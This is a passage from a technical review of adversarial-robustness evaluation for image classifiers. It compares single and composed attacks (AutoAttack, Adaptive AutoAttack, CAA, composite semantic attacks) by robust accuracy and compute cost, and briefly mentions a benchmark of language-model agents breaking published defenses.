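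The gains on models with random inputs are harder to explain. Yao and colleagues attribute them both to settings that use more computation and to a mix of APGD and PGD with several objectives. AutoAttack's version for randomized models averages 20 gradients per step, while the search may use up to 40 for APGD and PGD. Some of the gain may therefore come from better averaging, which a single attack could also use. Yao and colleagues ran the model ten more times on the final images and averaged the results, so chance successes do not inflate the scores.

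### A defense on which several attacks did help

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) presents the defense with the largest gain. The method trains a network to assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes on attacked images, then rejects any image whose highest probability is below a threshold. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.

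For a perturbation δ, the training target is a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰.

A perturbation that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ ≈ 0.35. With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is about 41%. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001, so the target is almost exactly 10% for every class.

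To succeed against this model, an attack must produce a wrong prediction with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues count an error if either the original or the attacked image passes the confidence threshold and gets the wrong label. They divide the number of errors by the number of test images with at least one version that passes. If 950 of 1,000 images meet that condition and 570 of them produce errors, the error rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%. Their own attacks, with a budget of 0.03, left the following robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

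| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 50 restarts of 200 steps | 90.2% |
| PGD maximizing the confidence in a wrong class, 11 starts of 1,000 steps | 37.0% |
| All the black-box attacks together | 50.7% |
| Everything together | 32.1% |

When the model could not reject images, PGD with cross-entropy fooled it on every one. But this attack only lowers the probability of the true class, so nearly all of its images fell below the threshold. Switching to an attack that maximizes confidence lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, with roughly the same total number of steps. Adding all the other attacks lowered it by another 4.9 points. This gain from composition is much larger than on ordinary robust models, but less than a tenth of the gain from switching to the better-suited attack.

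The objective accounts for only part of the 53 points. The defense leaves the network's output almost flat near the edge of the budget, and an attack needs a long run to find the few places where confidence is high. On SVHN, one run of the confidence attack, started from the original image, caused errors on about 5% of images after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000.

Repetition also matters more than usual. On SVHN, the best single run left 76.4% robust accuracy and all runs of all attacks together left 60.9%, a difference of 15.5 points. For an adversarially trained model, the difference was only 3.9 points. The separate results for each attack show that restarts of the confidence attack account for the whole 15.5 points, and the other attacks added nothing further on this defense.

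Adaptive AutoAttack found a similar approach on its own. Its three attacks on the CIFAR-10 model were two versions of Square and an APGD run that maximizes the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the true-class probability, an objective PMA later used. Together, the three left robust accuracy at 39.54%, slightly higher than the hand-made confidence attack did by itself. When Yao and colleagues let the search choose eight attacks instead of three, robust accuracy fell to 26.87%.

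This further drop of 12.7 points is the clearest evidence for combination in their study. The larger ensemble also beat everything Stutz and colleagues had tried, by about five points. The hand-made confidence attack is a fairer baseline than the three-attack ensemble, and the eight attacks left robust accuracy about ten points lower than it did. Its 37.0% comes from 1,000 images, with a margin of error of about three points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

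It is less clear that the eight attacks had to be different. Yao and colleagues don't list them, and some may be repeated runs of Square or APGD, just as two of the original three were versions of Square. The larger ensemble also had more computing time. Restarts helped a lot on SVHN, so the obvious test would be to run the confidence attack with enough extra starts to use the same time. If it also reached about 27%, the gain would come from repetition.

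### What the ablations show about combining

Yao and colleagues don't report robust accuracy after each of the three attacks, so their results don't directly show how much composing them helps. Their ablations, most of which use the nine defenses tested at 4/255, show how much a single attack can improve without being combined with others.

To isolate the effect of the settings, they limited the search to four older attacks with their original objectives. They compared the best of the four under default library settings with the best single attack after tuning. Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average. The drop was 17.7 points on a defense by Pang and colleagues and 0.1 points on the ordinary adversarially trained model. The tuned attacks typically took more than 60 steps instead of 40, with steps about four times as large. Large steps had also helped PGD on the defenses with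 distorted loss surfaces in Croce and Hein's evaluation.

In a test on 100 images, Yao and colleagues found that letting the search choose from all objectives, rather than only two simple ones, added another three points on average. Random guessing, which they call competitive, was only 1.3 points worse on average than their statistical search. The range of options therefore seems to matter more than the search method.

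The results for Guo and colleagues' randomized defense are odd. AutoAttack left 22.30% and the three searched attacks left 12.14%, but in the ablation PGD left 14.5% with default settings and 8.4% after tuning. If the scoring was the same, tuned PGD alone beat the ensemble of three searched attacks, and even untuned PGD beat AutoAttack by almost eight points. Yao and colleagues don't say how many images or random passes the ablation used, so the figures may not be comparable.

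In another test, Yao and colleagues made the search harder by adding eight useless attacks, which pick random points within the budget, and four useless objectives. Average robust accuracy over eight defenses rose only from 9.96% to 10.30%, still well below AutoAttack's 12.87%. Halving the number of images in the first sample raised it from 9.96% to 10.12%. They attribute this stability to redundancy among the three attacks, because the result is competitive as long as one of them is strong. If each attack broke a large share of images that the others missed, a poor choice for any of the three should have raised robust accuracy more.

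### Can a search replace an expert?

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that no automated tool, however sophisticated, will evaluate defenses comprehensively. Its main argument is an informal "no free lunch" principle: for any proposed attack, someone can build a defense that stops that attack without being robust. It also gives the example of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had tested on four of the thirteen defenses. On two of those, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attacks broke the defenses completely.

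The principle also applies to a search over a fixed set of parts. Such a search is one large attack procedure, so a defense could be built to stop every attack it can assemble. With a larger set, a defense is less likely to do this by accident, but it's still possible. The principle doesn't favor single attacks over combinations, since it applies to both.

Yao and colleagues reply that they want to automate only part of the process. They expect experts to keep inventing attacks and adding them to the tool, which handles the trial and error of combining and tuning them. They concede that the set of parts is inherently incomplete, and that the search doesn't model how long attacks take, so it may settle on a slow attack when a fast one exists.

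To see how far the tool gets without the right part, they compared it with three hand-made attacks outside its search space.

| Defense | Hand-made attacks | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 31.6% | 26.87% (eight attacks) |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 0.16% | 2.31% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0% | 3.07% |

For k-WTA, they deliberately removed NES from the search, and the tool selected three versions of Square instead. Their k-WTA model may differ from Croce and Hein's, since accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.40% on theirs and 18.50% on Croce and Hein's. The results still suggest that a search can often find a substitute for a missing attack, but on two of the three defenses the substitute was weaker than a single attack designed by someone who understood the defense.

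The comparison also favors the tool, because Yao and colleagues chose its parts by studying how earlier defenses had failed. Layer removal, for instance, comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which also includes several of the 24 test defenses. Defenses published after the tool would be a harder test.

Since then, some of the same researchers have tested whether language models can do the expert's part. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defenses and asked them to produce adversarial images. They counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value. In the final version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defenses, and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. On simplified versions written as teaching exercises, they broke 79% and 87%, respectively.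 These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

The ensemble's advantage here is simply coverage, because a defense counts as broken if any of the ensemble's agents broke it. For an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues showed where attempts failed by dividing the task into four stages and counting the implementations, out of 51 real-world ones, on which their best agent at the time completed each stage.

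| Stage | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Succeed with an iterative attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 occurred before the agent had any gradients to follow. In most of the other 11, the agent had gradients, but they did not point in a useful direction, and it never found a fix. Running more gradient attacks on the same faulty model would hardly have helped.

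## The cost argument: queries, run time and search time

On robust models, searched combinations of attacks rarely lower robust accuracy much further than AutoAttack does. They could still be useful if they reached the same figure with less computation. Mao and colleagues claim that CAA is six times faster than AutoAttack, and Yao and colleagues report that their searched attacks ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster on five adversarially trained models. Whether this favors composition depends on what the papers count as computation and on whether a single good attack would save as much of it.

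### What the papers count

Mao and colleagues count gradient evaluations, as do Liu and colleagues. For most attacks, this count equals the number of iterations. Melis and colleagues and *Adversarial Frontiers* count forward and backward passes together and call them queries. Yao and colleagues measure run time in minutes, which depends on the hardware and code, so their run times are comparable only with each other.

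The choice of unit matters because Square uses thousands of forward passes and no gradients. The table shows roughly how many forward and backward passes each part of AutoAttack uses on an image that stays correctly classified under all four. The APGD and Square rows follow from Croce and Hein's settings. For FAB-T, the query counts reported by Melis and colleagues imply about three passes per iteration, one of them apparently backward.

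| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD-T | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Square | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All of AutoAttack | 7,800 | 1,900 | 9,700 |
| CAA's ℓ∞ sequence for CIFAR-10 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |

Mao and colleagues call CAA "six times faster" than AutoAttack because they count 800 gradient evaluations for CAA and 4,850 for AutoAttack. But AutoAttack computes only about 1,900 gradients. The figure of 4,850 is exactly half of AutoAttack's 9,700 passes, so they seem to have counted every two passes as one gradient evaluation, even for Square, which uses no gradients. CAA needs six times fewer passes than AutoAttack but only 2.4 times fewer gradient evaluations.

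The number of passes is the better guide to run time, because one of Square's forward passes took only 9% to 26% less time than an average APGD-T pass on the three robust models that Melis and colleagues timed under ℓ∞. The sixfold figure is therefore plausible for this sequence, but CAA's other sequences save less. The ℓ2 sequence runs MT for 100 iterations per target, PGD for 125 and DDN for 1,000. This takes 2,025 gradient evaluations, slightly more than AutoAttack needs, or about 4,050 passes. The ℓ∞ sequence for ImageNet takes 1,500 gradient evaluations, or about 3,000 passes.

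### Why the order of attacks matters

These totals apply only to images that survive every attack. AutoAttack drops an image once an attack succeeds on it, so the average compute per image depends on the model's robustness and on the order of the attacks.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly. Attack A uses 100 passes per image and breaks 350 images. Attack B uses 900 passes per image and breaks those 350 and 50 more.

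| Order | Cost of the first attack | Cost of the second attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 650 × 900 = 585,000 | 685,000 |
| B, then A | 1,000 × 900 = 900,000 | 600 × 100 = 60,000 | 960,000 |
| B alone | 1,000 × 900 = 900,000 | – | 900,000 |

Robust accuracy is 60% in all three cases. Running A first takes 24% less computation than running B alone, although B would break every example that A breaks. This is the cost argument at its best, because the combination's only advantage is the computation it saves.

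In general, let A and B cost c_A and c_B per image and break shares a and b of the images when run first. If neither attack's success depends on the order, running A first is cheaper when

c_A + (1 − a)c_B < c_B + (1 − b)c_A, or equivalently a/c_A > b/c_B.

So the attack that breaks more images per pass should go first. AutoAE's greedy rule uses the same kind of ratio, and Liu and colleagues state that the resulting ensemble needs at most four times as many steps, in expectation, as the best possible one. But their definition makes the expected number of steps infinite if any image survives, so the guarantee is of little use for robust models.

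The order of the attacks also matters less on robust models. In the example, the 600 surviving images take 1,000 passes each whichever attack goes first. Changing the order reduces the passes only for the 400 broken images, from 360,000 in total to 85,000.

The saving over B alone can also disappear if B stops at its first success. Suppose B consists of nine runs of 100 passes, breaks 350 images in the first run, and needs five runs on average for the other 50. B alone then uses 600,000 passes, and running A first raises the total to 665,000.

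APGD-T seems to work this way. On the WideResNet that Melis and colleagues tested under ℓ∞, APGD-CE left 714 of 1,000 images unbroken. Nine full runs on all of these would have taken about 1,285 queries per test image, but APGD-T used 1,244. Running APGD-CE first, as AutoAttack does, may therefore use more queries than it saves.

AutoAttack's order wastes queries on Xiao and colleagues' defense. FAB-T runs before Square and uses 638 of the 1,818 queries per image without breaking any images. Square then breaks 109 of the 244 that remain. If Square ran first, FAB-T would not have to run on those 109 images, so it would use a little over half as many queries and the total would fall by about 16%.

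The fixed-budget ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* can't save queries by dropping images after a successful attack, because their attacks keep searching for smaller perturbations. However, one run covers every perturbation budget, while AutoAttack can use up to 7,566 queries per image at a single ℓ2 budget. But a single minimum-norm attack also covers every perturbation budget in one run.

### Savings from leaving parts out

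CAA's advantage almost disappears against a single attack. Mao and colleagues count 900 gradient evaluations for MT alone and 800 for CAA. The plain ensemble from the same pool also takes 800, so chaining the attacks took as many evaluations as running them separately.

APGD-T also takes 900, and on three of four models, robust accuracy under APGD-T was only about 0.1 points higher than under CAA. Replacing AutoAttack with APGD-T alone cuts the number of passes for a surviving image from 9,700 to 1,800. Switching to CAA's sequence would remove another 200.

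Melis and colleagues measured the queries and time saved by leaving out FAB-T and Square. Each cell gives the result with only APGD-CE and APGD-T, then with all four attacks. Query counts are averages per test image, and times are for 1,000 images.

| Model, ℓ∞ | Queries | Run time (seconds) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,440 / 6,683 | 556 / 2,449 | 32.2% / 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 1,260 / 5,792 | 139 / 548 | 41.4% / 41.4% |
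| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 1,262 / 5,755 | 1,392 / 6,046 | 41.8% / 41.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 629 / 1,818 | 193 / 672 | 75.6% / 86.5% |

On the WideResNet, 78% of AutoAttack's queries broke no additional image. Leaving out two of its component attacks made the evaluation 3.9 to 4.4 times faster on the three robust models, a larger speedup than Yao and colleagues' searched attacks achieved on any of their five models. The models and hardware differ, but each study measured its speedup against AutoAttack on its own machines. Most of the speedup therefore comes from using fewer attacks, which is an argument against large ensembles rather than for searched combinations.

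On Xiao and colleagues' defense, the same shortcut misses 109 breakable images in 1,000. Running Square on a sample of the surviving images guards against such misses and adds relatively few queries. For a 10,000-image test set and a model like the WideResNet, APGD-CE and APGD-T need about 14.4 million queries, and running Square on 200 surviving images adds at most one million, or 7%.

Using fewer test images also reduces computation without changing the attack. Wang used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test sets, which cuts computation by a factor of four. For a robust accuracy near 74%, this doubles the margin of error from about 0.9 to 1.7 points. The larger margin hardly matters for spotting a broken defense, but it is far too large for measuring composition gains of a tenth of a point.

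### Adding the search time

CAA's search took about three GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for three days. Bayesian optimization and reinforcement learning took five each and found weaker sequences. AutoAE needed about half as many GPU hours as CAA.

A search that costs S pays for itself after n evaluations if

n > S / (C_old − C_new),

where C_old and C_new are the costs of one evaluation with the old and the new attack. CAA's search tried 420 sequences on 4,000 images each, as many image attacks as 168 evaluations on the full CIFAR-10 test set. If the average candidate cost as much as the winner, and one ignores the savings from dropping broken images, CAA repays its search after about 34 evaluations that would otherwise have used AutoAttack. If they would have used APGD-T, it takes more than 1,300.

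The number of iterations also had very little influence on which sequence CAA selected. CAA's score gives 1,000 iterations the same weight as one broken image, and a sequence of three gradient attacks could use at most 600, so the iteration count could only break ties between such sequences. As written, the formula also leaves out MT's nine targets, so it counts 200 iterations for the selected sequence instead of 800.

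Yao and colleagues list attack time and search time separately, which makes the break-even points easier to calculate. Times are in minutes for 10,000 images.

| Model | AutoAttack | Searched attacks | Search | Search plus one run | Runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 818 | 226 | 761 | 987 | 2 |
| Wu and colleagues | 706 | 255 | 690 | 945 | 2 |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 604 | 261 | 565 | 826 | 2 |
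| Carmon and colleagues | 638 | 282 | 575 | 857 | 2 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 671 | 429 | 691 | 1,120 | 3 |

When search time is included, a single evaluation with the searched attacks takes longer than AutoAttack on all 24 defenses. The gap is smallest on Gowal and colleagues' model, where the attacks alone run 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack but the search and attacks together take 21% longer.

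The search takes this long because the trials for each selected attack add up to 11,200 image attacks, slightly more than the 10,000 needed to run that attack on the whole test set. Yao and colleagues call the overhead reasonable because it can't exceed four thirds of the time allowed for the final attacks. On Gowal and colleagues' model, however, the search took more than three times as long as the final attacks, which used only 226 of the 1,500 minutes allowed.

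A larger test set would help offset the search, since the number of trials doesn't grow with the number of images. On this model, the search would save as much computation as it uses at about 12,900 images, not far above the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set. On Sehwag and colleagues' model, that would take about 28,600 images.

Halving the search times would also bring the total time below AutoAttack's on four of the five models, provided that the attacks found were as fast and as strong. Yao and colleagues tried a halved search on eight defenses at 4/255, only one of which relied on ordinary adversarial training. Robust accuracy on that model rose from 44.69% with the full search to 44.93% with the halved one, compared with 44.78% under AutoAttack. The 0.24-point rise is small, but it is larger than the full search's 0.09-point lead over AutoAttack.

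On some weak defenses, the strength of the attack alone clearly justifies the extra time. The long search on adversarially trained k-WTA took 1,548 minutes, and the attack it selected took another 2,280, compared with 157 for AutoAttack, but robust accuracy fell by 47 points.

### When a searched attack can be reused

Reusing an attack means running it on other models, since there is no need to evaluate the same model on the same images twice. To test this, Mao and colleagues took the sequence they had found on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and ran it on six other adversarially trained models. The first three are CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, and the others are ResNet-50 models for different datasets. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, how much lower it was under the reused sequence, and how much further a new search lowered it.

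| Model or dataset | AutoAttack | Reused sequence's lead over AutoAttack (points) | Further gain from a new search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet | 50.27% | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Inception | 48.12% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| SVHN | 56.36% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| MNIST | 88.61% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.84% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A new search gained at most 0.17 points over the reused sequence, and on DenseNet it found the same sequence. One search therefore seems to be enough for ordinary adversarially trained models. AutoAE's ensembles and those in *Adversarial Frontiers* also worked about as well on models that weren't used to design them.

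Mao and colleagues warn that attack sequences are not guaranteed to transfer to other kinds of defense. Sun and colleagues' mixed results with the published sequences on Jin and Rinard's defense support this warning.

Yao and colleagues start every search from scratch and leave learning across models to future work. Their results suggest that reusing attacks from one model on another would work for the five robust models, where the search always chose a version of APGD first. On the unusual defenses, the first choices varied so much that an attack found on one may well fail on the next. Reuse is therefore most reliable on models where APGD-T does nearly as well without any search.

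## Combining different kinds of perturbation

Earlier sections compared AutoAttack with ensembles and sequences that all stayed within a single perturbation budget. An attacker who may also recolor or rotate the image has more options, and on adversarially trained models the gains from combining these changes are often tens of points rather than tenths of a point. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, which is usually the strongest single kind of change. A stricter baseline is an ensemble that tries each kind separately and keeps the best result for each image.

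### How the composite semantic attack works

The composite semantic attack of Hsiung and colleagues allows six kinds of change, within these limits:

| Change | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | any shift around the color wheel |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | up to 10° either way |
| Brightness | up to 0.2 added or subtracted, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | all color values multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
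| ℓ∞ noise | 4/255 on ImageNet, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN |

The brightness change alone can move every color value by 51 levels, while the noise can move it by at most eight.

The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose an order for the changes and a starting value for each setting.
2. Apply the first change and take up to ten gradient steps on its setting. Do the same for each later change, starting from the image so far. Stop as soon as the model makes a mistake.
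3. If the model is still right at the end, revise the order and try again, for up to five rounds.

The attack revises the order with the help of a blended image. If Aⱼ is the jth change and zᵢⱼ is the weight for putting it in position i, with the weights for each position and for each change adding up to 1, the blend after position i is

xᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ Aⱼ(xᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the attack uses only rotation and noise, and rotation has a weight of 0.7 in first position. The first blend is 70% rotated image and 30% noisy image. If more noise here would raise the loss, a gradient step increases its weight, and the attack rescales the table so that the sums are 1 again. Once noise outweighs rotation in first position, the attack applies noise first.

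Hsiung and colleagues also train models on these composites. They start from a model that already resists ℓ∞ noise, because training from scratch was unstable, and generate the training images with the composite semantic attack instead of PGD.

### Results on ImageNet

Hsiung and colleagues add the changes one at a time and report the success rate, which is the share of initially correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack. Their figure has no result for ℓ∞ noise alone, but their supplementary material includes one and is the source of the last two rows of the table.

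| Changes | Model trained on ℓ∞ noise | Model trained on composites |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 39.9% | 17.7% |
| with saturation | 45.8% | 19.8% |
| with rotation | 65.0% | 25.8% |
| with brightness | 76.9% | 29.6% |
| with contrast | 85.6% | 34.6% |
| with ℓ∞ noise | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| ℓ∞ noise alone, PGD | 46.3% | 57.9% |
| ℓ∞ noise alone, AutoAttack | 53.6% | 65.1% |

On the model trained on composites, attack success rises from 17.7% to 80.3% over the series. AutoAttack's noise alone reaches 65.1%, so the full mixture gains 15.2 points over the strongest single kind of change. On the model trained on ℓ∞ noise, it gains 41.9 points. Measured by robust accuracy, which counts all test images, the gains are 9.1 and 26.1 points, respectively.

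The same calculation gives large gains on the other datasets too:

| Dataset | Trained on | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ noise alone | All six changes | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | 49.2% | 3.7% | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | composites | 41.9% | 21.8% | 20.1 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞ noise | 44.2% | 10.6% | 33.6 |
| SVHN | composites | 38.2% | 28.2% | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ noise | 28.9% | 2.8% | 26.1 |
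| ImageNet | composites | 20.9% | 11.8% | 9.1 |

Training on composites cuts the gain by more than half, at the price of six to eight points of robust accuracy against noise alone.

These gains may be underestimates, because the mixtures use PGD for their noise while the baseline uses the stronger AutoAttack. With small mixtures, this mismatch can even make the measured gain negative. On all four CIFAR-10 models trained on composite attacks, a mixture of hue, saturation and noise left robust accuracy 0.2 to 1.6 points higher than AutoAttack's noise alone. The same mixture left robust accuracy 2.8 to 3.7 points lower than PGD noise alone.

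### What the order adds

Six changes can be applied in 720 possible orders. Hsiung and colleagues compared their learned order with random ones. For the full mixture on CIFAR-10, the learned order lowered robust accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points more than random orders did on four models trained on ℓ∞ noise, and by 10.3 to 11.2 points more on four trained on composites. On the two ImageNet models above, the differences were 4.3 and 6.7 points. They repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with ten different initializations, and the advantage was statistically significant on every model.

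They also tested fixed orders by pairing ℓ∞ noise with one other change on ImageNet. On the model trained on ℓ∞ noise, putting the noise second raised the success rate by 3.3 to 9.4 points, probably because noise has thousands of adjustable values, while a rotation has one, and can adapt to whatever came before it. When the noise came first, four of the five pairs did worse than AutoAttack's noise alone.

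How the attack adjusts the settings matters even more. When Hsiung and colleagues optimized all the settings together instead of one after another, the attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ noise fell from 95.8% to 72.0%. They suggest that the larger number of variables makes the joint search harder.

Their comparison of model rankings is less convincing. They ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench under AutoAttack and under the composite semantic attack. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.36 when the composite attack applied its perturbations in random order and 0.38 when it used a learned order. They conclude that tests with a single kind of perturbation may give a biased picture of robustness. But the rankings under random and learned orders correlated even less with each other, at 0.16, and with only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65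 could be due to chance. The full mixture of perturbations also left every ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model in their main results below 4% robust accuracy, where small differences can change the ranking.

### Choosing between kinds and mixing them

An attack that combines several kinds of perturbation can also use just one, by setting the others to zero. Some of its gain over the strongest single kind may therefore come from choosing the right kind for each image, which an ensemble of single-kind attacks could do without combining them.

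Hsiung and colleagues don't report results for an ensemble that tries each change separately, but their results for the individual changes give its maximum success rate. On the CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ noise, the five changes other than noise succeeded on 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4% of images. An ensemble of the five could succeed on at most 51.3%, and only if no two changes succeeded on the same image. The mixture of the five succeeded on 75.5%, so at least 24 percentage points came from mixing or from a more thorough search.

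A more thorough search is a plausible explanation, because gradient steps are bad at finding harmful rotations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to three pixels. An ℓ∞-trained model kept 33.24% accuracy against 200 gradient steps, 19.38% against ten random tries, and 6.02% against a grid of 775 combinations. Gradient steps get stuck because the loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary. Hsiung and colleagues' result for rotation alone may understate its harm for the same reason.

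The grid search also shows how much combining perturbations adds when weak search is not a factor. On the same model, rotation alone left 20.98% accuracy and shifts alone left 59.02%, so combining them gained 15 points over rotation. On an ℓ∞-trained MNIST model, rotation left 72.03%, shifts left 34.13% and both together left 1.20%, a gain of 33 points over shifts. An ensemble of the two separate attacks would have left at least about 7.5% on that model. When Engstrom and colleagues added PGD noise to the rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy were roughly additive.

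Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. They searched a grid of 300 rotations and shifts, kept the one with the highest loss, and then ran Liu, Cheng and colleagues' A³ on the result with a full noise budget of 0.031. The table shows robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 models that differ only in the attacks used for training.

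| Trained on | Noise alone | Rotation and shift alone | Better of the two per image | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 53.01% | 18.51% | 10.55% | 3.52% |
| Whichever kind is worse for the image | 50.66% | 77.39% | 49.86% | 14.25% |
| Both together | 39.84% | 68.01% | 38.62% | 19.40% |
| All of these in turn | 49.45% | 76.01% | 49.17% | 35.33% |

On the last model, choosing the better kind for each image gains only 0.3 points over noise alone, while mixing gains another 13.8. Mixing helps most on the second model, which was trained against an attacker who chooses between the two kinds. There, choosing gains 0.8 points over noise alone, and mixing gains another 35.6. Choosing and mixing contribute about equally only on the model trained on noise, at 8.0 and 7.0 points.

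The choice of noise attack can also matter more when noise is combined with another perturbation. On an MNIST model trained against whichever kind of perturbation was worse for each image, robust accuracy was three points lower under A³ than under PGD when the images weren't rotated, and 25 points lower when they were. Rowe and colleagues note that their method assumes the rotation that does the most harm alone is also the best one to add noise to. If it isn't, a joint search would find still larger gains.

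### Recoloring, warping and noise

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, recolored images with a single function for all pixels, so that pixels of the same color stay the same color. They combined this with ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255 and with a smooth warping that shifts parts of the image slightly. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, robust accuracy was as follows:

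| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recoloring | 59.2% |
| Noise | 53.6% |
| Warping | 26.6% |
| Recoloring and noise | 22.0% |
| Recoloring and warping | 17.5% |
| Warping and noise | 8.6% |
| All three | 5.7% |

Combining recoloring with noise gains 31.6 points over noise alone, although recoloring is the weakest of the three attacks on its own. Combining all three gains 20.9 points over warping alone.

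On one model trained against recoloring and noise together, combining warping, recoloring and noise was less effective than warping alone. The combination left 4.6% robust accuracy, compared with 2.7% for warping. A perfect search would never do worse with the combination, because it could leave out recoloring and noise. Laidlaw and Feizi optimized all the settings at once, the approach that did worse in Hsiung and colleagues' tests, so the other gains they report from combining perturbations may also be too low.

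### CAA without an overall budget

Mao and colleagues also tested CAA, their genetic search over attack sequences, without a limit on the total change. They attacked LLR and TRADESv2, two defenses that distinguish birds from bicycles and were the leading entries in a contest. An altered image counts as long as people can still clearly tell what it shows. The 19 attacks in the pool all came from the contest: 17 mild corruptions such as fog and blur, a search over rotations and shifts, and pixel noise from SPSA.

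Both defenses stayed at nearly 100% accuracy under each attack alone, but the searched sequences reduced accuracy to about zero on the 250 test images. This is the largest gain from combining attacks in any of the studies. Mao and colleagues conclude that the defenses had overfitted to the single attacks.

Composed attacks may also do better because their total perturbation is larger. Mao and colleagues illustrate five strong sequences, all ending with SPSA noise of up to 16/255. Four include fog, and one applies it twice. Nothing limits the total perturbation, so two layers of fog can obscure an image more than the contest's single layer. A fair single-attack baseline would also allow thicker fog or stronger noise, but they kept every attack at the contest's strength. Their result shows that the defenses fail just outside the conditions they were built for, but it doesn't show that the failure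 requires combining different kinds of perturbation.

### Separate and shared budgets

When each kind of change has its own full budget, combining them can produce images that no single kind can. For example, an attack on two gray pixels with values of 100 and 200 might be allowed to darken the whole image by up to 10% and use noise to change each pixel by up to eight levels. Darkening gives 90 and 180, and noise can then raise the first pixel to 98. Neither change could produce this result alone, because noise can't lower the second pixel by 20 levels and darkening lowers both pixels by the same percentage. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that this happens for any image that is not too dark. The gains from separate budgets come partly from these extra images, so the composite semantic attack's 26-point gain isn't directly comparable to an ensemble's gain of 0.1 points.

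*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced the closest thing to a like-for-like test, in which two kinds of change share one budget. The attacker uses a share β of the limit for one kind and at most 1 − β of the limit for the other. If the limits are a 30° rotation and noise of 4/255, for example, an even split allows 15° and 2/255. The paper compares this with the stricter baseline, in which the attacker uses the full limit of whichever kind works better on each image. It tests models trained against this baseline attacker, on 1,000 images per dataset.

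| Dataset and changes | Better kind per image | Mixed, shared budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise with rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise with rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise with ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

A linear classifier helps explain why combining two kinds of noise gains little. If the full ℓ∞ budget lowers its margin for the right class by 3 and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by 2, half of each lowers it by 2.5, so the attacker does better with ℓ∞ noise alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no split beats the better kind of noise on a linear classifier. Neural networks are close to linear near an image, and Tramèr and Boneh treat the 3.1-point gain as consistent with this prediction. The mixed attack still fools 31 more images, though, which could reflect some curvature in the model or a better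 search.

This reasoning fails for rotation because a rotation's effect isn't proportional to its size. A small rotation can move an important feature away from its usual position and leave most of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a simple statistical model, mixing rotation with noise is stronger than using either alone, even on certain linear classifiers.

Rowe and colleagues object that a shared budget restricts the attacker unreasonably. They see no reason for a rotation to use up part of the noise budget, since a rotated image looks the same to people with or without the added noise. The objection is good if the aim is to describe a real attacker. The shared budget is still the better test of what mixing adds, because it counts each change against the same limit.

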